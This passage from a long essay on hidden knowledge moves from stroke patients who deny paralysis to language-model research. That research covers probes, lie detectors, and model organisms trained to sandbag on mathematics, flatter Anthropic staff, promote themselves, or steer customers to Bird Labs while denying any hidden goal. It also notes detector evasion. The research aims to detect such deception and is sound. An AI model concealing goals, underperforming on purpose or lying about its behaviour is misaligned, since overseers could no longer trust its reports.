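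LF had no motive to hide from himself that a photograph showed someone he knew. Yet his answers failed to match his skin responses in much the same way as those of Gur and Sackeim's students. The students' brains were healthy, so a different mechanism may have produced their mismatch, but LF's case shows that a mismatch can occur without self-deception.

### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

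*The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes Mrs. M., a 76-year-old Californian who answered a doctor's questions from a wheelchair a few days after a stroke. She knew that she was in hospital and that her daughter had brought her there. She was equally sure that people were wrong to say her left side was paralysed.

Mrs. M. had anosognosia for hemiplegia, or unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives a rate of 10% to 18% for anosognosia among patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke. When a doctor asks them to clap, some patients with anosognosia raise one hand and say they have clapped. It is hard to tell what such patients know. Their paralysis is obvious to everyone else, and they have a strong reason to wish it weren't real, but the stroke may also have damaged the parts of the brain they would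 need to notice it.

Doctors have long suspected that some of these patients are aware of their paralysis at some level. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) repeats an observation that patients who deny the paralysis don't usually object to staying in bed. This is weak evidence, because most hospital patients follow staff instructions.

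Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007), in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, found better evidence with an attention test that included words related to the patients' disability. Paralysed patients who accepted their condition responded faster when the words were threatening, whereas patients with anosognosia responded more slowly. The researchers say this pattern resembles repression.

Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, studied 14 paralysed stroke patients, seven of whom had anosognosia. The patients heard incomplete sentences and had to avoid finishing them with the first word that came to mind. Compared with the aware patients, those with anosognosia were slowed more by sentences about disability than by sentences on other unpleasant subjects. Yet they said the sentences about disability didn't apply to them. Six of the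 seven showed this pattern individually.

The comparison was with other unpleasant subjects, so a general sensitivity to bad news can't explain the result. The patients responded differently to the subject of disability, but they could have done so without any belief that they were paralysed. Doctors and relatives had probably been telling them for days that they couldn't move, and the patients had been disagreeing. Sentences about disability might have slowed them because they had come to associate the subject with these arguments. Nardone and colleagues likewise attribute their effect to associations that patients had recently learned.

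### What the patients try to do

If patients knew at some level that one arm was paralysed, we might expect this to affect how they used their arms. A person with only one working hand can carry a tray of glasses by holding it under the middle, but someone who thinks both hands work will grip one end and expect the other hand to lift the opposite end.

In *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) gave 30 patients with damage to the right side of the brain tasks that were easier with two hands but possible with one. Those with anosognosia and a weak arm tended to approach the tasks as if they could use both hands. V. S. Ramachandran let patients with anosognosia choose between a one-handed and a two-handed task. They chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials, and kept failing without becoming frustrated or learning from it.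 In *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995), he concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of their paralysis.

That conclusion may be too broad. A later paper by Cocchini cites studies in which patients with anosognosia found successful one-handed ways of doing two-handed tasks or avoided activities that would be dangerous for them. It also notes that some patients with anosognosia have only mild or moderate weakness, so trying to use both hands may be less unreasonable for them. The patients who avoid danger give the strongest evidence of knowing about their paralysis, because the truth guides what they do as well as how quickly they respond to a sentence. The patients who kept choosing two-handed tasks may not have known about their paralysis, or may have been unable to use that knowledge when choosing.

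*Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) describes a woman who told her doctor to step aside so that her paralysed leg wouldn't kick him when it moved. After he repeatedly confronted her with the evidence, she said, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am". But when he asked soon afterwards whether she believed this, she said no. Her warning about the leg suggests that she sincerely expected it to move. Her brief admission looks more like politeness than a sign that she secretly believed she was paralysed.

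### Cold water in the ear

Some patients who deny their paralysis temporarily admit it after a doctor runs cold water into one ear. The water stimulates the vestibular system, which helps people keep their balance and sense their position. When Ramachandran did this to a patient, BM, she said that she had been paralysed continuously for several days. He took this as a repressed memory coming to the surface. Patients may later deny ever having made the admission.

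BM's remark about the past is more interesting than her admission that she couldn't move at that moment. If she remembered being paralysed on earlier days, her brain had stored that information while she was denying it. But she may have worked it out on the spot. She knew she had been in hospital, and once she could tell that her arm didn't move, she could reasonably conclude that it hadn't moved since the stroke. Asking her about a particular failure that she had denied when it happened, such as dropping a cup on Tuesday, would help tell these apart. An accurate account, with details that nobody had told her since, would be much harder to explain as a fresh conclusion.

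The treatment also gives some reason to doubt that a wish causes the denial, because cold water doesn't make paralysis less frightening. Bottini and colleagues report that weak electrical stimulation of the brain can also restore awareness temporarily. In one patient this worked only when he tried to move with his eyes open. Defenders of a psychological explanation can reply that stimulation might weaken a defence as well as repair a damaged process.

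### A motive or a fault in monitoring

From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that anosognosia was a motivated denial of illness. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before their strokes. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, patients with anosognosia had more often coped through denial than patients aware of their condition. Relatives may have remembered past episodes of denial more readily after seeing a striking one. Still, *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* also concludes that psychological defence plays a part, citing signs of implicit awareness, changes in awareness over time and the dramatic effects of treatments such as psychotherapy.

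A rival explanation concerns how the brain tracks movement. When people decide to raise an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and compares this prediction with signals from the arm. If the comparison fails, a patient may intend to raise her arm, receive no warning that it hasn't moved, and conclude that she has raised it. She would be sincere and ignorant of her failure to move it.

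The strongest evidence against a purely motivational explanation is that anosognosia occurs much more often when the left side of the body is paralysed. In the studies that Langer and Bogousslavsky cite, it affected 28% to 85% of patients with strokes in the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body, and 0% to 17% of those with strokes in the left half. Doctors may miss some cases after strokes on the left because these often damage language. But most people are right-handed and would presumably find losing the use of their right arm at least as upsetting. The denial can also be very specific. Bottini and colleagues note that patients may accept that they have lost feeling on one side and still deny that they can't move it.

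In Scientific American's *Mind Over Body*, Ramachandran's patients had to judge whether a stooge pretending to be paralysed could move. One patient correctly saw the stooge as paralysed, but others apparently didn't. A wish to be healthy gives people little reason to deny someone else's paralysis, so their mistake points to damage in the system that represents bodies. However, Langer and Bogousslavsky cite other patients who recognised their own disability when asked about it in the third person. Those patients could use the information, but lost access to it when the question was about "you". Either a motive or damage to how they represented themselves could explain this.

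Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, induced positive and negative emotions in stroke patients with anosognosia. Only negative emotion affected the patients' awareness of their paralysis. Emotions affect attention and memory in everyone, so this result doesn't show that the patients were protecting themselves from the truth.

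Fotopoulou's experiment gives some of the best evidence of implicit awareness, but she explains the denial by brain damage rather than a wish. According to King's College London, she suggests that damage to the anterior insula, and perhaps to other areas, keeps patients from integrating their memories and the accompanying emotions into a stable awareness of themselves. If she is right, a patient can have information about her paralysis and sincerely deny it because of the damage alone. Anosognosia would then be a poor answer to Mele's challenge, since no motive would be involved. Both explanations may be partly true, since damage to monitoring could leave a patient unsure whether her arm had moved, and a wish could then determine what she concluded.

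### A scan of a man who said he was blind

*Deciphering the Neural Signature of Conversion Blindness* describes a young man who had spells of blindness after a close friend's death, with no known brain damage that could explain them. Researchers scanned him while he said he couldn't see and again five days later, after his sight had returned. Both times, the basic visual areas of his brain responded normally to a flickering checkerboard. But during the blindness, his visual cortex responded less than usual to more complex pictures with social and emotional content. Other areas, including some that help regulate emotion, were more active and more closely coupled with the visual areas.

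The normal response to the checkerboard shows that information from his eyes was reaching his visual cortex. It doesn't show that he knew what was in front of him, because the processing that seemed reduced was the kind he would need to make sense of a picture. A liar who was trying hard not to pay attention might produce a similar scan. The active areas are also weak evidence of an emotional motive, since each is involved in many other functions. He was blind at the first scan and sighted at the second, so some of the difference might be because he was more used to the task by then.

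### Finding recognition and a motive in the same person

LF's skin responses are the clearest evidence here of recognition without awareness, and the anosognosic patients who avoid danger come closest to having an unacknowledged belief. Gur and Sackeim's second experiment gives the most direct evidence of a motive, because changing how the students felt about themselves also changed their answers. But none of these studies establishes that a motive hid a belief from the person who held it.

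The concealed information test could be better at telling hidden knowledge from ignorance if researchers used it on people who have a reason to forget. The teenagers in Roy-Chowdhury's study misremembered their low mathematics grades more often than their high ones, perhaps because the memories had faded. An examiner could read out a teenager's true mark among four similarly low marks, so that the true one would be no more upsetting than the rest. If the memory had faded, the true mark would produce the strongest response only about one time in five.

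If it fell there much more often, the teenager would still have some record of the mark. The examiner could then repeat the test with high marks that teenagers had misremembered. If skin responses revealed a record of the forgotten low marks but not of the forgotten high ones, ordinary forgetting would be a poor explanation. It would begin to seem that the teenagers still had the unwelcome marks in memory but something was preventing recall.

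## Can a language model's internal states show that it knows what it denies?

A skin response is a single number that can mean many things. With an openly released language model, researchers can record every number it computes while answering a question, ask the same question a thousand times, and change the numbers to see how they affect the answer. This should make hidden knowledge easier to tell from ignorance than it is in a teenager who has forgotten a bad mark. But internal states that carry information about the truth don't necessarily amount to knowledge, and this is easiest to see in models that aren't hiding anything.

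### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models contain more facts than they state. They first needed a definition of knowledge that they could measure. For each question, they collected plausible answers and formed every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. They then scored each answer using some information from the model. By that scoring method, the model's knowledge of the fact is

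K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

If K is 1, every right answer scores above every wrong one. Random scores would give about 0.5.

In one example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both right. But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the wrong answers were "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". Matching each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

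The simplest score is the probability that the model will write each answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. "Volvo" scored higher than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scored higher than none, so K was 3/8. Gekhman and colleagues also asked Gemma whether each answer was true and scored it by the probability of the word "True", which raised K to 5/8. Finally, they trained a probe to judge answers from Gemma's activations. It ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K was 8/8.

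They count a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was 40% higher on average, for example 0.7 instead of 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral's model and 14% for Meta's Llama. In a smaller test of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, it was 12.5%.

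The researchers had each of the three models answer every question 1,000 times. For 56% of the questions, all the answers were wrong. They then added the right answer to the list by hand, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Someone who saw only the model's 1,000 answers to one of those questions would have had good reason to think it didn't know the right answer.

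Nobody had trained these models to conceal which company makes a bus. Gekhman and colleagues compare them to a person with a word on the tip of their tongue, and they also resemble Kate, the student who panicked in her history test. But their definition of perfect knowledge requires only that correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%, while the incorrect "BMW Group" got 6.5%. Taken at face value, those figures mean that each correct answer was more likely to be wrong than right.

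Output probabilities can also reveal more than the answers do. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested whether models could tell valid cases from invalid ones. The difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated the two with an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe raised the AUROC by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion.

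The models' answers were often wrong because their threshold for saying "yes" was in the wrong place. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30% for valid cases and 5% for invalid ones. It will answer "no" to nearly all of them, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. The same problem of the criterion arose with the blindsight patient GY.

### Does the model know, or does the probe?

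Researchers train a probe on many examples labelled right or wrong, so the probe itself might learn some of the facts. If its training examples included the fact that Volvo makes buses, it could recognise that answer even if Gemma did not know it. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all subjects and answers from the training questions out of the test questions.

This stops the probe from relying on memorised facts, but right answers might still differ superficially from wrong ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that, when models write their own answers, a simple classifier using ten surface features of those answers matched or beat probes on new material.

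A probe may also be detecting something about the question. Many researchers have found that they can predict from a model's activations whether it is about to answer correctly, which makes it look as though the model knows whether it knows. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same questions to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and using one model's activations to predict whether another would be right, for example using Gemma's activations to predict whether Llama would be right. On mathematics questions, these outside probes did about as well as probes that read the model itself. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three models.

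We could similarly use a classmate's quiz to predict fairly well which questions Ellen, the failing biology student, got wrong, because some questions are hard for everyone. Likewise, any two of the three language models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave slightly better predictions than any other model's. When the researchers also used a larger model as an outside source, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. The advantage grew in the later stages of each model's computation, as one would expect if it came from the model's success or failure in retrieving a fact. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

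Activations carry some information about what a particular model has in memory, but a probe that predicts correct answers mostly detects how hard the question is. These probes read the activations before the model had answered. They could predict that Llama would get a question wrong, but this does not show that Llama recognises a particular answer as false.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that something inside a model should meet before we treat it as a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree.

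The first condition is accuracy, which means that what a probe reads from a model should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Researchers test this condition most often, but probes can pass it for the wrong reason. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their statements included no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had also trained on some other negated sentences, which showed that they weren't detecting truth.

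Coherence requires the probe's readings to fit together. If the probe shows that a model believes "Paris is in France", it should also show that the model disbelieves "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't. But coherence is too easy to satisfy. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe could get coherent results by detecting what most Westerners believe.

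A probe may detect popular opinion rather than the model's own belief. If so, it will flag a model's denial that Paris is in France whether or not the model has any view of its own. To find out which the probe detects, researchers need to test it on a truth about which there is no popular opinion, such as a secret that only one model has.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading beliefs work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. Even for statements about cities, the pattern that separated true from false differed between positive and negative sentences. A model could in principle track truth differently for different subjects, but researchers would then have trouble reading its beliefs on any subject they hadn't studied.

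Use, the condition closest to the graded test for tacit knowledge, requires the model to use the information as a believer would when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella on a rainy day. Researchers could alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, then ask again. If the model now recommends holding up a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Use is harder to establish than this example suggests, because a believer's behaviour also depends on what they want. A model trying to mislead people, for example, would use the truth to choose its falsehoods.

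The information about the Volvo B58 mostly fails to meet this last condition. It was in Gemma's activations, but Gemma never gave "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 answers. The information did have some influence when the researchers asked whether that answer was true. This puts it somewhere between the enlarged pupils that Hess's men couldn't report and a fact that someone knows but can't bring to mind.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) shows why researchers have to test separately whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Luikham gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a fact and a situation that might lead it to conceal that fact. A probe reading the activations while the model wrote its answer separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98. At the last word of the question, before the answer began, the AUROC was only 0.60.

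Luikham then tried to change the model's behaviour by adding a pattern associated with deception to its activations, or subtracting it. The patterns that worked best came from the last word of the question, where the probe could detect almost nothing. Subtracting one such pattern turned 97% of fabricated answers into honest ones, and subtracting another turned 86%, compared with 35% for random patterns, although the model fabricated few answers to begin with. A pattern in a model's activations can therefore be a good sign of deception without controlling it.

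### Checking the belief before testing the detector

To measure how well probes detect lies, researchers need models that are definitely lying, so they train model organisms to deny a secret. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the statement is false. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe that it is green, or may produce "green" by reflex. A good lie detector would not flag the answer in either case, and anyone who had labelled the answer a lie would wrongly conclude that the detector had failed.

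The researchers therefore have to show that the model believes the sky is blue while it says otherwise. But Cooney and colleagues point out that showing this is already a kind of lie detection. This means researchers can only use models whose lies somebody has detected in at least one setting. They would have to leave out a model whose belief left no sign anywhere, which would be the hardest case for any detector.

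Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms that other researchers released and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be hiding. The team that built one family had written that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

They then trained 13 models of their own, of seven types, from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One type invents academic citations about AI safety, and another deliberately does badly at mathematics when the question is in English. Two types assume the user's gender, as Cywiński and colleagues' models do: one treats every user as a woman, the other as a man. Of the remaining three, one avoids helping with anything that could increase animal suffering, one flatters users who seem to work at Anthropic, and one promotes itself over rival AI systems. All the models deny their behaviour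 when asked about it.

To create each model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret behaviour and had the original Qwen follow them on about 2,000 questions. Another model cleaned up the responses, and the researchers trained Qwen on them with the instructions removed. The finished models write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, when a user asks a model that treats users as women what the user's gender is, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then replies that it has no information.

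The researchers kept only answers in which the reasoning clearly showed the secret belief. This is good evidence, but they had trained the models on examples of this kind of reasoning, so the models might have been reproducing it. They needed to test whether the belief affected tasks outside the training.

One of their tests asks the model to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner" into French. The English sentence doesn't show the speaker's gender, but the French past participle does. A man would write "je suis allé" and a woman "je suis allée". The model wrote "allée", and later in the passage it used "contente", the feminine form of "pleased". It combined its secret with a rule of French grammar, which is much closer to what a believer does than repeating a trained answer would be. But a general bias could produce the same result, as with Cywiński and colleagues' models.

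Across many such tasks, the models built on the older Qwen showed the trained assumption 60% of the time, and those built on the newer one 78%. Even models that firmly held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because a good answer often doesn't depend on that belief. Cywiński and colleagues' female version still treated the user as a man on 23% of these tasks. The mathematics models did best. Their reasoning mentioned deliberate underperformance on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as hedge-fund interview puzzles.

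Cooney and colleagues then tried four detectors. One was another language model that read the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, and two were probes. For the fourth, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

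The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie. On the trained models, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. At 0.65, a detector flags lies 30 percentage points more often than honest answers, and at 0.50 it flags both equally often. The detector that reads the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had chosen the test cases for having the belief visible in that reasoning.

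Part of the fall came from badly placed cut-offs. One probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. The researchers had set its cut-off using ordinary conversations, and it didn't suit the trained models.

Training also explains only part of why detection got worse. When Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, two of the three detectors already performed close to chance. Only the best probe did well on the instructed model and worse on the trained one, so training seems to have made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

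### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got better results from most of the same models in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations, about half of which contained a falsehood that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. The contradictions let them label the falsehoods without deciding what any model believed. They then tested whether the probes would also detect lies that nobody could spot by reading the conversation.

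Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven types of model from Cooney and colleagues, in the newer version of Qwen, and trained an eighth. The eighth steers business customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company called Bird Labs, but when asked, it denies having a hidden goal of promoting the company. One of the other models, which has never had that goal, gives the same denial. They removed the chain of thought from both conversations, so nothing in the text showed which denial was false. Their probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of about 31.

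This is the situation in which Ellen's words alone were useless. It also avoids the problem of popular opinion, since nobody has a view about which language models favour Bird Labs. But the first model had trained extensively on conversations about Bird Labs and the other hadn't, so the probe might instead have detected that the subject was familiar.

A second experiment makes this less likely. Each conversation with the Bird Labs model starts with a line that marks the user as a business customer or a free one. The model recommended Bird Labs to business customers on 158 of 159 questions about chips. It never did so with free users, where its training had kept it close to the original Qwen. It denied to both groups that it had the goal. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, even though the model, the subject and the question were the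 same.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different character with free users, and that this character believes it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is honest, although the same model would be lying if one line of its instructions were different. However, the denials to free users tended to score higher than the model's denials of goals it never had (AUROC 0.75), so some trace of the goal may remain.

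The experiment also makes it hard to say what "the model" believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a model's default belief, which is what it consistently answers as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. That works well for a question like the capital of France, but both of the Bird Labs model's characters are ordinary assistants, and they differ on what researchers want to know.

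The probe distinguished a model's lies about its own goal from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of at least 0.90 in five of the eight models, and of 0.81 and 0.83 in the two models with a secret about gender. With cut-offs that wrongly flagged at most 2% of honest denials, it caught about 40% of the lies in a typical model. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a denial is a lie by at least 20, but the lack of a flag divides them by only about 1.6. A model might also have learned to evade the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to evade a similar method, and recommends combining such readings with other checks.

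The researchers also tried a much simpler method. After each denial, they asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. For the model that treats users as women, it scored 0.97 and the probe scored 0.81. So the probe detected nothing that the model's output probabilities couldn't also reveal, although the model's written answers concealed it. Together with reasoning that openly states the secret, this makes most of these models look more like liars than self-deceivers.

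A question asked after the denial also raises the same difficulty as Ellen counting her unanswered questions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers asked models about a secret value and treated the later reading as the belief the models had held before the question. The paper argues that such a reading may show only what the model favours when the reading is taken. In the Bird Labs experiments, the conversation didn't contain the information that the model's denial was false, so the model must have got it from somewhere else. But it may not have been using that information when it wrote the denial.

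Hollinsworth and colleagues' results conflict less with Cooney and colleagues' than the headline figures suggest, because those figures use different measures, AUROC and balanced accuracy. In a closer comparison that used AUROC for both, the median was 0.94 for the new probe and 0.75 for the older one. Roughly half or more of the difference arises because the new probe reads activations from several stages of the computation and many words at once. The researchers haven't separated the effects of the other changes, such as the different training data. On the model that does badly at mathematics, the new probe did slightly worse than the older one.

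### When the probe finds nothing

The probe's one clear failure was on that mathematics model. In the main test, it separated the model's lies from its honest denials with an AUROC of only 0.63, and flagged 5% of the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the probe may have had little to detect in those conversations because the model didn't really believe that it did badly on purpose. The probe might also have missed something the model knew.

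The researchers give three reasons. First, this model reasoned differently from the others. Another model would reason "I know the user is male", while this one would reason that it had been trained to underperform, which a person could accept about themselves on someone else's word. Second, these lies were also the hardest to detect with a second method, in which another language model answers questions about the activations. Third, when the researchers started the conversation with a mathematics question and the model's own bad answer before asking about its goal, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

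The last result shows that the probe can detect this lie in some circumstances, but not what the model knew earlier. Seeing a wrong answer gave the model new evidence that it underperforms. It may have recognised only then that its denial was false, or the example may have led it to recall something it already knew. The other seven models' scores also rose, though mostly by less.

Explaining the failure this way also risks making it impossible for any result to show that the probe missed a belief. The researchers had included these denials in the test because the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour, and Cooney and colleagues had found similar reasoning on 94% of new mathematics problems. If such reasoning counts as evidence of belief when the probe succeeds, it should also count when the probe fails. The model may have had the belief while it was reasoning but not afterwards,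 since the researchers deleted the reasoning before they took the probe reading. That would reconcile the evidence, but the same deletion didn't stop the probe from working on most of the other models.

To tell whether the probe is weak or the model is ignorant, we need evidence of knowledge that comes from neither the probe nor the model's statements about itself. For example, the researchers could test whether the mathematics model's wrong answers depend on the right ones, as they do when a model scores below chance. If they do in conversations where the probe finds nothing, the probe has missed something. Even then, the model might not represent the fact that it is underperforming, just as a person can have a habit without knowing about it.

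### Larger models that gave nothing away

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models conceal what they knew about a subject, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gave a password. They then tried to identify the concealing models with automatic classifiers. On models with more than 70 billion parameters, the classifiers did no better than chance.

This need not contradict the studies of probes, because the classifiers were given only text that the models wrote, not their activations, and the text had nothing to do with the secret. Ashok and colleagues had the models write short stories because an auditor may not know which subject a model is hiding. A model that is hiding facts about athletes tells no lie in such a story, and may not be using those facts at all. Hollinsworth and colleagues, by contrast, asked directly about the secret and examined the activations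 that accompanied the denial.

The failure also occurred only when Ashok and colleagues instructed models to hide a subject. The classifiers struggled with these models and failed completely on the largest ones, but they were right more than 95% of the time when models had been trained to hide it. The training in *Seamless Deception* made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive, which the classifiers could pick up on. This result seems to conflict with Cooney and colleagues' finding that detectors do worse on trained lies, but they trained their models on fluent answers, so their detectors had no such flaws to pick up on.

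A model's size alone doesn't seem to make its deception undetectable. Luikham's probes worked well on a model with 70 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on 31 models that were following instructions to lie. The models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. However, signs of concealment in what models write about other things do seem to fade as the models get larger.

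Even a perfect classifier score in *Seamless Deception* wouldn't have shown that a model had hidden knowledge. The classifiers had to distinguish concealing models from the ordinary models they came from, and both kinds knew about athletes. The experiment didn't include models that had never learned anything about athletes and truthfully said so, so it couldn't show whether a classifier can distinguish a model that hides its knowledge from one that has none.

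## Is the problem the same for people and for machines?

Suppose someone is sure that Ellen secretly knows she is failing biology. The same person laughs at the idea that a language model could secretly know anything, even the model that steers business customers towards Bird Labs while denying that it has any such goal. Ellen and the model both deny something true, and both behave in ways that fit the truth better than the denial. The argument that this person is applying a double standard has four steps:

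1. Nobody can observe another's belief directly. Observers infer it from what a person or a model says and does, and from internal signs such as skin responses or activations.
2. In people and in models, the same conduct can come from hidden knowledge, from a reflex or from ignorance.
3. How strongly evidence supports hidden knowledge depends on the evidence, and not on whether it comes from a person or a machine.
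4. So a standard that denies hidden knowledge to a model on certain evidence must also deny it to a person on the same evidence.

The argument doesn't settle whether either of them knows. Mele could accept it and say that neither does, while someone impressed by the Bird Labs experiments could say that both do.

Some critics will reject step 1 for people. They know many of their own beliefs without studying their behaviour, and they reasonably assume that other people do too. This helps with ordinary beliefs, but not with a belief that its owner isn't aware of.

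Other critics will reject step 2 for machines. If belief requires consciousness, or living among the things the beliefs are about, a language model may have no knowledge to hide, which would leave reflex and ignorance as the only possibilities.

Step 3 has a different weakness. A likelihood ratio depends on how often the evidence would appear without the knowledge, and that can differ between people and machines. In the earlier invented example, Ellen's avoidance had a ratio of 20 because it was only 3% likely if she was ignorant. Suppose a model playing a student in a simulation leaves the same email unread. It has learned from many stories in which students in trouble avoid their teachers, so it might do this 30% of the time with no information about the grades. Other things being equal, the ratio would then be only 2. The starting odds can differ too. The argument therefore supports using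 the same rule for people and machines, but possibly with different numbers.

### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Interpretationists have an answer to the critics of step 2. Daniel Dennett pointed out that the best way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as wanting to win and knowing the rules, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a stricter version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On their definition, a system, whether made of neurons or silicon, has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

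On this view, Ellen believes she is failing if we can predict what she does by assuming that she believes it. This works well for her hurried exits but badly for her cheerful remarks, so an interpretationist might have to say that she is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether language models are predictable in this way. They used 500 cases for each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decision questions included an instruction to act if the probability was above a threshold,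 such as 10%, or offered a bet that would win nine points or lose one.

They then assumed that a single number, z, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β separately for each question. Together, α and β determine a tipping point, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. β determines how sharply the model's answers change around that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tipping point is 10% and β is 2. The model would say yes half the time at a degree of belief of 10%, about 84% of the time at 20%, and about 18% of the time at 5%.

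The test was to estimate z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a formula fitted to two of the fields also worked well on the third, so its success didn't depend only on quirks of particular questions.

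In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The stated probability was therefore good evidence of what these models would do, but the experiment gave them no reason to mislead anyone. The same method could be used where models do have a reason. If a model states a 5% chance that a patient has kidney disease, but its 13 decisions fit a degree of belief of 60%, those decisions show that it has information its statement leaves out.

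Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could believe all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A clinic's spreadsheet could calculate one risk score for each patient and compare it with 13 cut-offs. It would do better on the kidney questions than any language model, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can answer that the spreadsheet handles one narrow subject, whereas the models handled three and could follow instructions in ordinary English. This is sensible, but it means predictability isn't enough for belief and the information must also be useful for many purposes. The experiment tested this only for single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

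### Talking about belief without having any

A language model learns from text in which people constantly say what they believe, doubt and know. It could learn to use these words correctly without having any of the states they describe.

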